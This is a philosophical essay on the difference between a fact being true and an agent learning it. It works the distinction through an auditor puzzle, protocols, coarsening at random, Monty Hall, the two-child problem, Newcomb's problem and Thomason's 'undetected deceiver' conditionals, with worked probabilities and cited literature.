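# Learning a Fact and the Fact Being True: How an Agent Should Model Its Own Evidence in Decisions

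## A fact being true and a fact being learned

A fact being true and an agent learning it are separate events, where an agent is anyone with beliefs and choices to make. The standard account in epistemology and decision theory treats them as one event. In that account, the agent learns a fact, revises her probabilities, and picks the act with the best expected result. Usually the difference between the two events has no practical effect, but in some cases it changes the probabilities and therefore the right choice.

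A small investment decision shows the difference between a fact being true and a fact being learned. There are two accounts, A and B. Each is sound with probability 1/2, independently of the other. An auditor who has examined both says "A is sound" whenever that is true. She says "B is sound" only if A is unsound and B is sound, and she says nothing if neither is sound. You know she works this way. You can invest in A, which earns you $100 if A is sound and costs you $60 if it isn't. The auditor says "B is sound". Should you invest?

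| Account A | Account B | Probability | What the auditor says |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | 1/4 | "A is sound" |
| sound | unsound | 1/4 | "A is sound" |
| unsound | sound | 1/4 | "B is sound" |
| unsound | unsound | 1/4 | nothing |

B is sound in the first and third rows. If you keep only those rows, A is sound in one of the two, so the probability that A is sound is still 1/2 and investing has an expected gain of $20. But the third row is the only one in which the auditor says that B is sound, and A is unsound there. Once you hear the auditor say it, the probability that A is sound is 0, and investing is certain to lose $60.

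### One rule, two events

The probability an agent gives to a claim is her *credence* in it. *Conditioning* on a piece of evidence E means discarding every possibility in which E is false and rescaling the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as two steps: drop the credence of the incompatible possibilities to zero, then multiply the others by a common factor so that they sum to one. The second step preserves ratios, so if you thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another, you still do. As a formula, the credence in a hypothesis H after conditioning on E is

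P(H | E) = P(H & E) / P(E).

If H is "A is sound", conditioning on B's soundness gives H a probability of (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2, while conditioning on the auditor's remark gives 0 / (1/4) = 0. Both calculations use the same rule, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that E must be all the evidence the agent has just received. Only the second calculation meets that condition, because "B is sound" is only part of what you received.

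E stands for a fact about the world, and L(E) for the separate fact that the agent has learned E by a given time. Here E is the fact that B is sound, which has probability 1/2, and L(E) is the fact that you have heard this from the auditor, which has probability 1/4. The two are easy to confuse because classic statements of the rule mention both at once. *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2016) quotes an early version by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which concerns the degree of belief one should have after observing a fact. The phrase "the fact observed" could mean either the fact or the observing of it.

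The figure of 1/2 is still correct for a bet on A that is conditional on B being sound. If, before the auditor speaks, someone offers you a ticket that refunds your money if B is unsound and otherwise pays $1 if A is sound, fifty cents is a fair price, because the terms depend on whether B is sound, not on whether anyone hears about it. If the ticket instead refunds your money unless the auditor says that B is sound, it is worth nothing. Teaching material from the summer school of SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probabilities, makes the same distinction between an event F occurring, which is the condition for a contingent price to hold, and the bookmaker learning that F occurs. Adopting the contingent price as your new credence once you have learned F is therefore a further commitment, which you can reject and still have consistent prices.

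### Protocols

The result in the example depends entirely on the auditor's habits. If you had asked her only "Is B sound?" and she had truthfully said yes, the probability that A is sound would have stayed at 1/2. Suppose instead that she always makes one true statement if she can, and tosses a coin when both are true. You then hear "B is sound" with probability 1/8 from the row where both accounts are sound and 1/4 from the row where only B is, so the probability that A is sound is (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3. The same true statement, "B is sound", can therefore lead to a probability of 0, 1/3 or 1/2 that A is sound.

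A *protocol* is a rule that fixes what an agent would be told or shown in each possible state of the world. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (1992) used a puzzle about three prisoners to argue that conditioning is strictly legitimate only if the probability model includes a protocol for new information. A guard tells one prisoner that another, Carl, will be released, and Shafer distinguishes the event that Carl will be released from the event that the guard says so. An agent who conditions on information without modeling how it arrived is open to paradox and perhaps to manipulation by the people supplying it.

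That standard is demanding, as Shafer knew, because most information in daily life is unexpected. Nobody lists beforehand the remarks a neighbour might make, with the probability of each in every state of the world. Shafer concedes that conditioning without a protocol can still be persuasive if nothing has systematically biased the choice of what you hear. He would have liked to state that requirement more exactly, but the obvious way is to specify a random mechanism for choosing the information, which would itself be a protocol. This seems to me to describe the problem correctly without solving it. One still has to judge informally whether a source is selective, and a source like the auditor can be very selective without ever lying.

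### The world and the agent's information

To represent both E and L(E), a model needs possibilities with two parts. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, describe a situation as a pair (w, l), where w is the actual world and l is the agent's local state, which they take to be the list of observations the agent has made so far. They call the set of worlds the "naive" space. The "sophisticated" space contains whole histories, each with a world and the agent's observations in it. For the auditor, the naive space has four members, one for each combination of sound and unsound accounts. The sophisticated space also has four, because the auditor's remark depends only on the state of the accounts. For the coin-tossing auditor, the sophisticated space has five, because she can make either of two remarks when both accounts are sound.

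Grünwald and Halpern give an example similar to the auditor, in which a jailer avoids saying that prisoner c will be executed whenever he can truthfully name someone else. If he does name c, the listener can rule out every world in which he could have named someone else. They argue more generally that being told something may give more information than its truth does. They also explain why people keep using the smaller space. If each of 100 people may or may not have a disease, there are 2^100 worlds even without counting what the agent might hear, and the probabilities of the messages are often unclear. Their model also makes simplifying assumptions, including that the agent remembers every observation and that the world stays the same while she observes it.

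An agent's *epistemic state* is everything she knows and believes at a given time. A model can represent it as a single variable, with one value for each possible state. Yudkowsky (2012) remarks in *Skill* that assigning a probability is a reminder that one is in such a state, because reality is one way or the other and only beliefs come in degrees.

Alfred Korzybski's saying that the map is not the territory means that a description is different from the thing it describes. Here, E belongs to the territory, while L(E) concerns the agent's map. But the agent and her map are also part of the territory. Korzybski noted, in a passage quoted in The Map Room's *A Deep Dive on 'The Map Is Not the Territory'*, that an ideally correct map would contain a map of itself, and a map of that map, without end. No agent can draw such a map, because a model of the whole environment would need a self-model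 as big as the agent, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Embedded World-Models* (2018).

In ordinary English, people can only learn what is true, so L(E) implies E. But people do become certain of false things, and Rescorla argues that a rule for revising credences ought to cover these cases, since scientists condition on instrument readings and readings can be wrong. If a forger had written the auditor's message and you didn't suspect it, your epistemic state would be the same as if the message were real. On Rescorla's account, conditioning on E is the right response when new certainty in E causes all the other changes in the agent's credences. When something else has also changed them, conditioning on E alone can give badly wrong results.

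Rescorla gives the example of a vase seen in dim light. Before looking, you give credence 1/4 to its being blue, 1/4 to green and 1/2 to neither. The glimpse rules out "neither" and leaves you with credence 1/100 in blue and 99/100 in green. The strongest proposition you've become certain of is "blue or green". If you had only conditioned on that, your credence that the vase is green and a fair coin has landed heads would be 1/4. Given your actual credences for the colours, it is 99/200, nearly twice as high. Conditioning on what you became certain of therefore leaves out part of how the glimpse changed your credences.

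### When the difference matters

If the agent learns E exactly when E is true, then E and L(E) hold in the same possibilities, so conditioning on either gives the same result. This is true of the auditor who truthfully answers the single question about B, and approximately true of a thermometer on the wall that you read every morning. A weaker condition is also enough, and we can use the Monty Hall problem to state it exactly.

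The distinction matters when learning E carries more information than E does, as with the original auditor. An agent who conditions only on E then leaves out part of her evidence, and she should condition on L(E) instead.

Another problem arises when learning E would prevent something that E makes likely. Say a friend is secretly planning a party for you on Saturday. Supposing that she is, you will very probably be surprised. Then you find the guest list. You have now learned what you were supposing, and you will not be surprised. Your earlier conditional credence was still reasonable, because it covered all the worlds in which the party was being planned, and in most of those you hadn't found out. You are now in one of the few where you have, so that earlier credence is no guide to the one you should have after the discovery.

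L(E) may also depend on the agent's own conduct. Suppose a source in a ministry passes documents only to reporters he expects to publish them, and he is a good judge of reporters. The documents are genuine whoever gets them, but whether a given reporter sees them depends on what she would do with them. So when she is deciding whether to publish, the fact that she has the documents already reflects how she was likely to decide. Conditioning on L(E) doesn't settle what she should do, because she also has to decide whether to evaluate the single act or the *policy* behind it, a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make. Decision theorists disagree about which to evaluate, and explaining their disagreement requires a way to diagram causes.

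### Causal diagrams, observing and intervening

A causal diagram consists of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the standard name, directed acyclic graph, and calls a variable's direct causes its parents. The auditor's diagram has three variables:

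A → report ← B

A and B are independent, so there is no arrow between them. The probability of any full combination is P(A) × P(B) × P(report | A, B), where the last factor is the auditor's protocol. If you left out the report, the model would still describe the accounts accurately, and you would get 1/2 from it.

When you observe a variable, you find out the value it took in the normal course of things, which is evidence about its causes. An *intervention* sets the variable from outside, which cuts the arrows into it. Suppose a prankster replaces the report with a slip reading "B is sound", and you know this. The slip depends on neither account, so the probabilities of A and B both stay at 1/2. The report's effects, such as what an unsuspecting investor does after reading it, would follow as before. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, observing gives P(A | report), which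 is 0 here, and intervening gives P(A | do(report)), which is 1/2.

People use the same arrows in causal diagrams to mean different things. Dawid (2024) surveys these meanings in *What Is a Causal Graph?* and prefers diagrams with extra, non-random nodes that indicate interventions. For the auditor, the extra node would be a switch pointing into the report, set either to "left alone" or to a particular message. One diagram can then cover both cases. Drawing what an agent knows is harder than drawing what someone has done to a variable, and can wait for more cases.

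### Newcomb's problem

The difference between observing and intervening becomes contentious when the variable is one's own choice. The standard example comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. You know these rules but not her prediction.

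| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. To apply it, you calculate the expected payoff conditional on each act. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box (0.9 × $1,000,000) and $101,000 for taking two (0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000), so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected payoff for any accuracy above 50.05%.

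*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Your choice can't affect a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. Let p be your credence that the opaque box contains the million. Taking only that box then has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has $1,000 more, whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

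In a causal diagram, your character influences both the prediction and your choice, the prediction determines the contents of the box, and the contents and your choice together determine your payoff. If you treat your choice as something you observe, it is evidence about your character and therefore about the contents of the box. If you treat it as an intervention, you cut the arrow from character to choice, so your choice is no longer evidence about the contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as the contrast between auspiciousness and efficacy. It also gives a more ordinary case with the same structure, in which two isolated players of a prisoner's dilemma know that they think alike. Each player's cooperation is a sign that the other will cooperate but does not cause the other to do so.

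The usual objection to CDT is that people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that someone who got the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor looks at you, but that actually taking one box is still irrational. I find that combination uncomfortable but not inconsistent, since the disposition affects the prediction and the later act does not.

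In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) observes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and proposes to look at how the predictor could actually work. A predictor who uses ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to conflict, and Neal would take both boxes against her. But Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that the simulation would also be conscious on a functionalist view, which defines a mind by how its states function. A participant who is deliberating then can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. Because her choice would affect what goes into the box if she is the simulation, Neal concludes that even CDT then recommends taking only one box.

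## Monty Hall: how a fact is revealed

The Monty Hall problem is a probability puzzle named after the host of an American game show. There is a car behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and a goat behind each of the other two. You pick a door, say door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show you a goat and asks whether you'd like to switch to door 2. The puzzle is whether you should switch.

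The puzzle became famous through Marilyn vos Savant's magazine column in 1990. Fallis and Lewis point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that the column's wording doesn't specify whether the host has to show a goat, whether he has to offer the switch, or how he chooses if both of the other doors have goats. Readers usually assume that he always opens one of the other two doors, shows a goat and offers the switch, and that he picks at random when he has a choice. It helps to leave that last assumption open, so let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1.

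| Car is behind | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| door 1 | (1 − q)/3 | q/3 |
| door 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| door 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The last column adds up to (1 + q)/3, which is the probability that he opens door 3. The car is behind your door in q/3 of that. So once he has opened door 3, your door wins with probability

(q/3) / ((1 + q)/3) = q/(1 + q),

and door 2 wins with probability 1/(1 + q).

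| Host's habit when the car is behind door 1 | Your door | Door 2 | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| never opens door 3 (q = 0) | 0 | 1 | is certain to win |
| tosses a coin (q = 1/2) | 1/3 | 2/3 | doubles your chance |
| always opens door 3 (q = 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | makes no difference |

Let E be the fact that the car is not behind door 3. Conditioning on E removes one of three equally likely doors and gives your door probability 1/2. This result is the same for every q, because E is only about where the car is. L(E) is the event that the host has opened door 3. E has probability 2/3 and L(E) has probability (1 + q)/3, so the two are equal only if q = 1. In that case, the host opens door 3 whenever the car isn't there, so you learn E exactly when E is true, and 1/2 is right. If q < 1, the host sometimes opens door 2 even though E is true.

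A player who conditions on E sees no reason to switch. If she stays, she wins a third of her games against the coin-tossing host, when switching would have won two thirds. She can do better without knowing q by deciding beforehand to always switch. She then loses only when her first door has the car, so she wins two thirds of the time whatever q is, even if the host chooses q after guessing what she will do.

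Fallis and Lewis complain that many published arguments for switching reach the right answer by bad reasoning. One popular argument says that the two doors you didn't pick had a combined probability of 2/3, all of which passes to door 2 once the host has eliminated door 3. This argument wrongly gives door 2 a probability of 2/3 for every q. It also fails for a host who opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. He is as likely to do that with the car behind door 1 as with the car behind door 2, so each door has probability 1/2. And if the host offers the switch only to players who have already picked the car, switching always loses. Fallis and Lewis recommend asking instead how likely the evidence was on each hypothesis. For the usual host, the evidence has probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and probability 1 if it is behind door 2, so door 2 is twice as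 probable as door 1.

The older puzzle of the three prisoners has the same structure. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will die, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer names b. Prisoner a corresponds to your door, q is the probability that the jailer names b if a goes free, and a's chance of going free is again q/(1 + q). If a conditions only on the fact that b will die, his chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same would happen if the jailer named c, so a can predict before asking that he will become more hopeful.

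Someone could make money from this by trading a ticket that pays $6 if prisoner a goes free. Prisoner a would sell the ticket for $2 before the jailer speaks and buy it back for $3 afterwards, so he would lose $1 whoever goes free. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) call it *sure loss* when a probability moves in the same direction whatever the agent learns.

### The two-child family

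In Monty Hall, the host visibly decides what to show you, but in other puzzles that decision is hidden. For example, someone picks a two-child family at random, and you learn that it has at least one boy. What is the probability that both children are boys? Boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl are about equally likely to begin with. Conditioning on "at least one boy" removes girl-girl and gives 1/3.

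Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, argues that 1/3 is right only for some ways of finding out. If someone looked at one child at random and it was a boy, the answer is 1/2. If your informant reports a girl whenever she can, she will report a boy only when there are two, and the answer is 1. He works through a similar set of protocols with two-headed, two-tailed and ordinary coins. For the family they come out like this:

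| How the informant decides what to report | Chance she reports a boy | Chance she reports a boy and there are two | Probability of two boys, given her report |
|---|---|---|---|
| a boy whenever there is one | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| the sex of a child picked at random | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a girl whenever there is one | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| a boy only if there is also a girl | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the third divided by the second, which is Hutchison's replacement rule. Write X for "two boys", Y for "at least one boy" and Y* for "the observer has found out that there is at least one boy". The new probability of X should be P(X & Y*) / P(Y*), not the usual P(X & Y) / P(Y). Hutchison's Y* corresponds to L(E) here. The usual formula still works if the observer finds out Y exactly when Y is true, but he notes that this is unusual because many things are true without our finding out.

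Ignoring this can lose you money. In one of his examples, a scrutineer tosses a coin and inspects the family only if it lands heads. If she finds exactly one boy, she turns on a green light. If she finds two, she tosses again and turns on the light only if she gets another head. The light comes on with probability 5/16, and it comes on with two boys in the family with probability 1/16, so the probability of two boys given a green light is 1/5. Suppose you pay her $1 whenever the light comes on and she pays you $4 if there are two boys. If you used a probability of 1/3, you would expect to gain 33 cents a game. You actually lose 20 cents a game on average, even though she never tells you anything false.

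The obvious defence of the ordinary rule is that the observer should condition on *all* her evidence, including what she knows about the source. Hutchison answers with a case where the observer knows the protocol in advance. Eve draws a coin at random, takes it behind a screen and comes back showing Adam one face. She has already told him that she will show a tail if the coin has one. Adam sees a head. According to Hutchison, because Adam already knew her procedure, all he has newly learned about the coin is that it has at least one head, so the ordinary rule should apply. The rule gives a probability of 1/3 for two heads, but the correct probability is 1, because Eve would have shown a tail if the coin had one.

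A defender can reply that Adam has also learned that Eve *showed* a head, which doesn't follow from the coin's having one. That reply is correct, but it concedes most of Hutchison's point, because it replaces Y with Y*. He acknowledges that people who do these calculations often use Y* already. He objects that textbooks use "evidence" sometimes for the fact and sometimes for the finding of it.

The confusion matters outside puzzles too. Hutchison criticises philosophers of science who hold that observing a consequence of a hypothesis can never make the hypothesis less probable. Suppose there is flu about, and on your way to work you are 20% confident that both secretaries are away. You then read in a note on your desk that one of them is away. This is a consequence of your hypothesis, because if both are away, then one is. Yet your confidence that both are away should fall sharply, because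 the other secretary is the person most likely to have written the note.

The subject of a message may not matter at all to what an observer can learn from it. If Eve mentions that her coin is bronze only when it is bronze and has two heads, then "it's bronze" proves that it has two heads, although the metal has no connection with the faces. If she instead said that two plus two is five, and only when the coin had two heads, an observer who understood her habits would learn just as much about the faces.

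### Coarsening at random

Statisticians have an exact condition for when it is safe to ignore the protocol. They call it *coarsening at random*, or CAR. "Coarsening" means that instead of the actual world w, you learn only that the world is in some set U. In words, the condition is that the probability of getting the message U is the same in every world where U is true. In the version Grünwald and Halpern use,

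P(message U | w) = P(message U | w′)

for all w and w′ in U that have positive probability. To see why this is enough, note that the probability of w after the message is proportional to P(w) × P(message U | w). If the second factor is the same throughout U, it cancels, and what remains is P(w | U), the result of conditioning on the fact alone.

Monty Hall fails the test. When the host opens door 3, the message is the set {door 1, door 2}. He sends it with probability q if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2, so CAR requires q = 1. When he opens door 2, the message is {door 1, door 3}. He sends it with probability 1 − q if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 3, so CAR requires q = 0. No host can meet both requirements. Grünwald and Halpern likewise conclude that, whatever the jailer's protocol, conditioning on the bare fact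 is wrong for at least one of his answers.

They also prove that CAR seldom holds. It is guaranteed only when no two messages can be true together, as with the answers to a single yes-or-no question. If there are two possible messages and either might be sent, CAR requires the probability that both are true to be 0 or 1. With three messages, it can hold in only four arrangements. In one of these, exactly two of the three messages are true in every world, and each is sent half the time when it is true.

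That arrangement arises naturally if the host opens a door *before* you pick one, choosing at random between the two goats. He then opens door 3 half the time whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so CAR holds and the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. The 50-50 answer that most people give in Monty Hall is therefore correct for this very similar game. Monty Hall differs because the host cannot open the door you have picked.

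CAR also holds whenever a question is chosen independently of the state of the world and you then get the true answer. Grünwald and Halpern compare this to choosing a sensor at random and reading it. Missing data in a study can work this way too, if the reason a value is missing is unrelated to what the value would have been. Nobody can check from the data alone whether CAR holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof that any pattern of message frequencies is compatible with some model in which CAR holds, though such a model may have to give zero probability to worlds you had thought possible.

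### When nobody knows the protocol

In practice you often have no idea what q is. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, consider a medical test that is never wrong, for a disease that 1% of patients have. One patient's result is missing. If positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing, the patient is healthy with probability 0.99. But if only positive results go missing, the patient certainly has the disease, and if only negative ones do, the patient is certainly healthy. They conclude that without any information about how results go missing, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and they recommend finding out more about the test.

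They treat Monty Hall the same way. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, your door's probability could be anything from 0 to 1/2. They count an option as strictly preferred only if it is better under every protocol you can't rule out. Switching is no better than staying when q = 1, so neither option is strictly preferred. They still call switching "almost-preferred", because you should accept any payment, however small, to switch. If the host might also have left all the doors closed, switching is no longer even almost-preferred, since he might open a door only for players who have picked the car.

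This seems too cautious for the standard game. Before the host acts, always switching wins with probability 2/3 and always staying wins with probability 1/3, for every q, so it would be worth paying to be a switcher. After he acts, whichever door he opens, the analysis no longer supports paying anything, because your door's probability has widened from exactly 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2. You knew in advance that this would happen. Gong and Meng discuss this widening, called *dilation*, and stress that whether it occurs depends on which updating rule you use for imprecise probabilities. A contestant who settled on a good plan before the host acted can still carry it out.

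Another approach is to choose one answer that does well under any protocol. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which you try to forecast well and the host tries to make your forecasts as bad as possible. For Monty Hall, the best forecast is 1/3 for your door and 2/3 for the other, the same as for the coin-tossing host. A common penalty for a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Under this penalty, the forecast of 1/3 and 2/3 averages about 0.64 whatever q is, while the forecast of 1/2 and 1/2, which comes from conditioning on the bare fact, averages about 0.69. Conditioning on the bare fact therefore does worse on average against every host. This includes the host with q = 1, because the forecast of 1/2 and 1/2 is wrong whenever that host opens door 2.

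Van Ommen and colleagues also give the example of a fair die, where you know that the only possible messages are "1, 2, 3 or 4" and "3, 4, 5 or 6". If you hear "1, 2, 3 or 4", conditioning gives each of those numbers a probability of 1/4. The robust forecast is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, since a 3 or a 4 might have led to the other message. However, in some games the method's answer depends on how you penalise bad forecasts, and van Ommen and colleagues admit that real informants rarely try to be as unhelpful as possible. The method also requires a list of the messages you might have received.

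Shafer doubts that such a list always exists. *Comment* (Shafer 2021) describes a protocol as a branching tree of everything you might learn and when. Three yes-or-no observations give 8 possible histories and 256 events, but only a few of those events correspond to a point in the tree. You could never be in the position of having just learned any of the others. Shafer therefore considers it an illusion that you can update on any event. Bayesians commonly answer that you should condition on everything you've learned, including the fact that you learned it. Shafer replies that this requires a probability model of your whole learning process, and that once this requirement is stated openly, it is obvious that people often can't meet it. He concludes that updating rules are one limited set of tools, and that we also need ways to weigh evidence nobody anticipated.

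He is right that nobody has a full protocol for ordinary life, but you often don't need one. To compare two hypotheses after a message, you only need to know how much more likely the message was under one than under the other, and you can consider this after the message has arrived. The person who finds the note about the secretaries can see that the note would be much harder to explain if both secretaries were at home in bed.

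### Learning how a fact is true

Hutchison and Shafer focus on how information reaches you, while Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, focuses on what that information suggests about *how* E is true. For example, "Al's coin or Betty's coin landed heads" could be true because of Al's coin, Betty's, or both. Conditioning on the statement makes it certain but leaves the relative probabilities of these possibilities unchanged. Yablo argues that learning E often gives you some idea of how it is true, and that those relative probabilities should then change.

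Suppose a curtain closes before either coin lands, and someone then holds up a sign, as arranged, saying that at least one landed heads. The probability of two heads is 1/3, as conditioning on that fact gives. Now suppose instead that half the stage stays open and you see one coin land heads, but can't tell whether it is Al's or Betty's. The strongest thing you can say about Al's and Betty's coins is still that at least one landed heads. But the probability of two heads is now 1/2, because you know nothing about the hidden coin.

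Yablo's rule for such cases is *active conditioning*. You consider each thing m that the learning event might have shown you, and average:

P_new(H) = Σ P_new(the event showed m) × P_old(H | the event showed m).

At the half-open stage, the event showed either Al's coin landing heads or Betty's, with probability 1/2 each. In either case the other coin has a 1/2 chance of heads, so the probability that both landed heads is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

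Ordinary conditioning gives the same result if the model includes what you saw. Either person's coin may be on the open side, and the coins can land in four ways, which makes eight equally likely possibilities. The visible coin lands heads in four of them, and both coins land heads in two of those. Yablo accepts that nothing is definitely wrong with this treatment of the example. But he thinks a full description of a real learning event would be bafflingly complicated, and that it is unrealistic to suppose people had credences conditional on it all along. This is close to Shafer's objection, although Yablo responds with a new rule. The rule requires weights for what the event might have shown, and he grants that no algorithm will supply them. It therefore adds little where you can write down the protocol, as with Monty Hall, and is most useful where you have a fair idea of what you saw but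 couldn't have modelled seeing it beforehand.

Yablo also applies the rule to statements that are true in exactly the same worlds. Suppose a doctor tells you that your ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken", which is logically equivalent to "sprained". If a break had probability 1/2, independently of a sprain, conditioning on the content leaves it at 1/2. Yablo thinks it should go up. If the doctor is equally likely to have found just a sprain, which leaves the probability of a break at 1/2, or both a sprain and a break, which raises it to 1, the new probability is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. Even if this number is right, it may not require a new rule, because a doctor who had seen only a sprain would be unlikely to add "or sprained and broken". Yablo acknowledges that one could model the exact wording as evidence, but dislikes the approach.

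### How people play

Wilcox (2024) reports in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* that most untrained players in experiments stay with their first door and think the two closed doors are equally likely. He found that wrong answers came from people who knew how likely the host was to open the door in each case (50% if they had picked the car and 100% if they hadn't) but didn't use this to revise their probabilities. This counts against the explanation that they had in mind an unusual host for whom 1/2 is the right answer.

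His first experiment compared an untrained group with a group trained to imagine many games. You picture 30 games, with the car behind each of the three doors in ten of them. The host opens door 3 in five of the ten games where the car is behind your door, and in all ten where it is behind door 2. He therefore opens door 3 in 15 games, and switching wins ten of those. The training had a large effect on how many people gave the correct probabilities. A second experiment compared the training with two standard ways of explaining the puzzle. Only the training also improved answers to a modified version, which fits Wilcox's criticism that the standard explanations lead to the same answer however the host behaves.

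Burns and Wieth (2004), in *The collider principle in causal reasoning*, trace the mistake to the causal structure of the game:

your first pick → door the host opens ← location of the car

Your pick and the car's location are independent, but both affect which door the host opens. Researchers on causation call such a common effect a *collider*. Your pick is not evidence about where the car is until you see which door he opens. The auditor's report on two accounts is also a collider.

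Burns and Wieth ran four experiments in which they recast some versions of the puzzle as a competition to make the causes easier to see. Suppose there are three boxers, one of whom can beat anybody. You back one of them, the other two fight, and you may then switch to the winner. It is fairly clear that winning the fight is evidence that he is the unbeatable one. People solved the competitive versions more often. They also gave better answers to questions about how the game worked and what would happen if its causal structure were different. People who got those questions right tended to solve the puzzle whichever version they had.

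That last result is only a correlation, and people who are good at puzzles might do well on both. The training result is better evidence, because when Burns and Wieth taught people the collider principle, the benefit carried over to the standard game with doors. This is compatible with Wilcox's finding, because a player can know exactly how the host behaves and still not realise that the door he opened is evidence about the one he left closed.

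## The undetected deceiver: supposing something and finding it out

In Monty Hall, learning a fact gives you more information about the world than the fact itself contains, because of how the host picks what to reveal. Sometimes the only extra thing you learn is that you have learned the fact, and even that can change a decision. The philosopher Richmond Thomason devised sentences that illustrate this. *New Surprises for the Ramsey Test* (Willer 2010) uses this version: "If Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it."

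You could have excellent grounds for saying this. Sally is clever, and the people she deceived in the past never noticed. Suppose you then find her letters and learn that she is deceiving you. You believe it and drop the sentence, just as you stopped expecting to be surprised by the party once you had found the guest list. You don't combine the sentence with the discovery and conclude that you don't believe she is deceiving you.

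### A bet on never finding out

Say the probability that Sally is deceiving you is 0.1. If she is, you would find out 5% of the time, and you would never wrongly think you had found out. A contract pays $100 if she is deceiving you and you never find out. (The money goes to your children after your death, since paying you would give the secret away. Assume you care about their money as much as your own.)

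| | Probability | Contract pays |
|---|---|---|
| Sally is deceiving you and you never find out | 0.095 | $100 |
| Sally is deceiving you and you find out | 0.005 | $0 |
| Sally is honest | 0.9 | $0 |

The contract is worth $9.50 today. Let E be the fact that Sally is deceiving you. If you suppose E, you keep the first two rows, and the contract is worth 0.095/0.1 × $100 = $95. If you learn E, you are in the second row, and the contract is worth nothing.

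You find the letters, and a broker who knows nothing about them offers you the contract for $60. If you buy it, you are certain to lose the $60, because the contract is worthless whenever you have learned E. But by a common statement of the rule for rational choice, "on learning E, do what is best given E", buying looks like an expected gain of $35, since the contract is worth $95 given E. That value comes from deceptions you never discover, and you can apply the rule only after you have discovered one. The rule also fails if you already own the contract and someone offers you $20 for it, since you would turn the money down.

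Conditioning on L(E) fixes both mistakes. L(E) is true only in the second row, so the contract is worth zero, and you refuse to buy it but agree to sell it.

$95 is still a fair price today for a version of the contract that refunds your money if Sally is honest. It is also what the contract is worth to a friend who knows about the deception and doesn't change your chance of finding out, because her knowledge is compatible with your ignorance. So L(E) has to specify *who* has learned E. Soria Ruiz (2017), in *Thomason (Un)conditionals*, points out a similar contrast in ordinary speech. "If my coworkers hate me, I have absolutely no idea" is a puzzle for theories of conditionals, but "If Alice's coworkers hate her, she has absolutely no idea" isn't, as long as Alice is not in the conversation.

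Coarsening at random, the condition that makes it safe to ignore a protocol, doesn't help here. Suppose every deception has the same 5% chance of being discovered, whatever Sally's motives or methods. Then the condition holds for possibilities that describe only Sally, and conditioning on E gives you the right probabilities for why she is deceiving you and how long she has been doing it. Conditioning goes wrong only for claims that depend on what you know, but the contract depends on such a claim.

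### The Ramsey test

Philosophers mostly discuss Thomason's sentences as a problem about the word "if". In a 1929 footnote, Frank Ramsey described two people who are unsure about p and wonder whether q is true if p is. They argue by "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge", and so fix their degrees of belief in q given p. This is the *Ramsey test* for conditionals. Ramsey adds, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, that these degrees of belief become void if p turns out false, which makes them rather like bets that are refunded.

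The footnote can support two tests for whether you should accept "if p, q". The first is whether you would accept q if you came to accept p. The second is whether your conditional probability P(q | p) is high. Ernest Adams based a theory on the second test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* treats that theory as the most fruitful development of Ramsey's idea. The two tests usually agree, but "If Sally is deceiving me, I'll never find out" passes only the second. Its conditional probability is 0.95, but if you came to accept that she was deceiving you, you would have found out.

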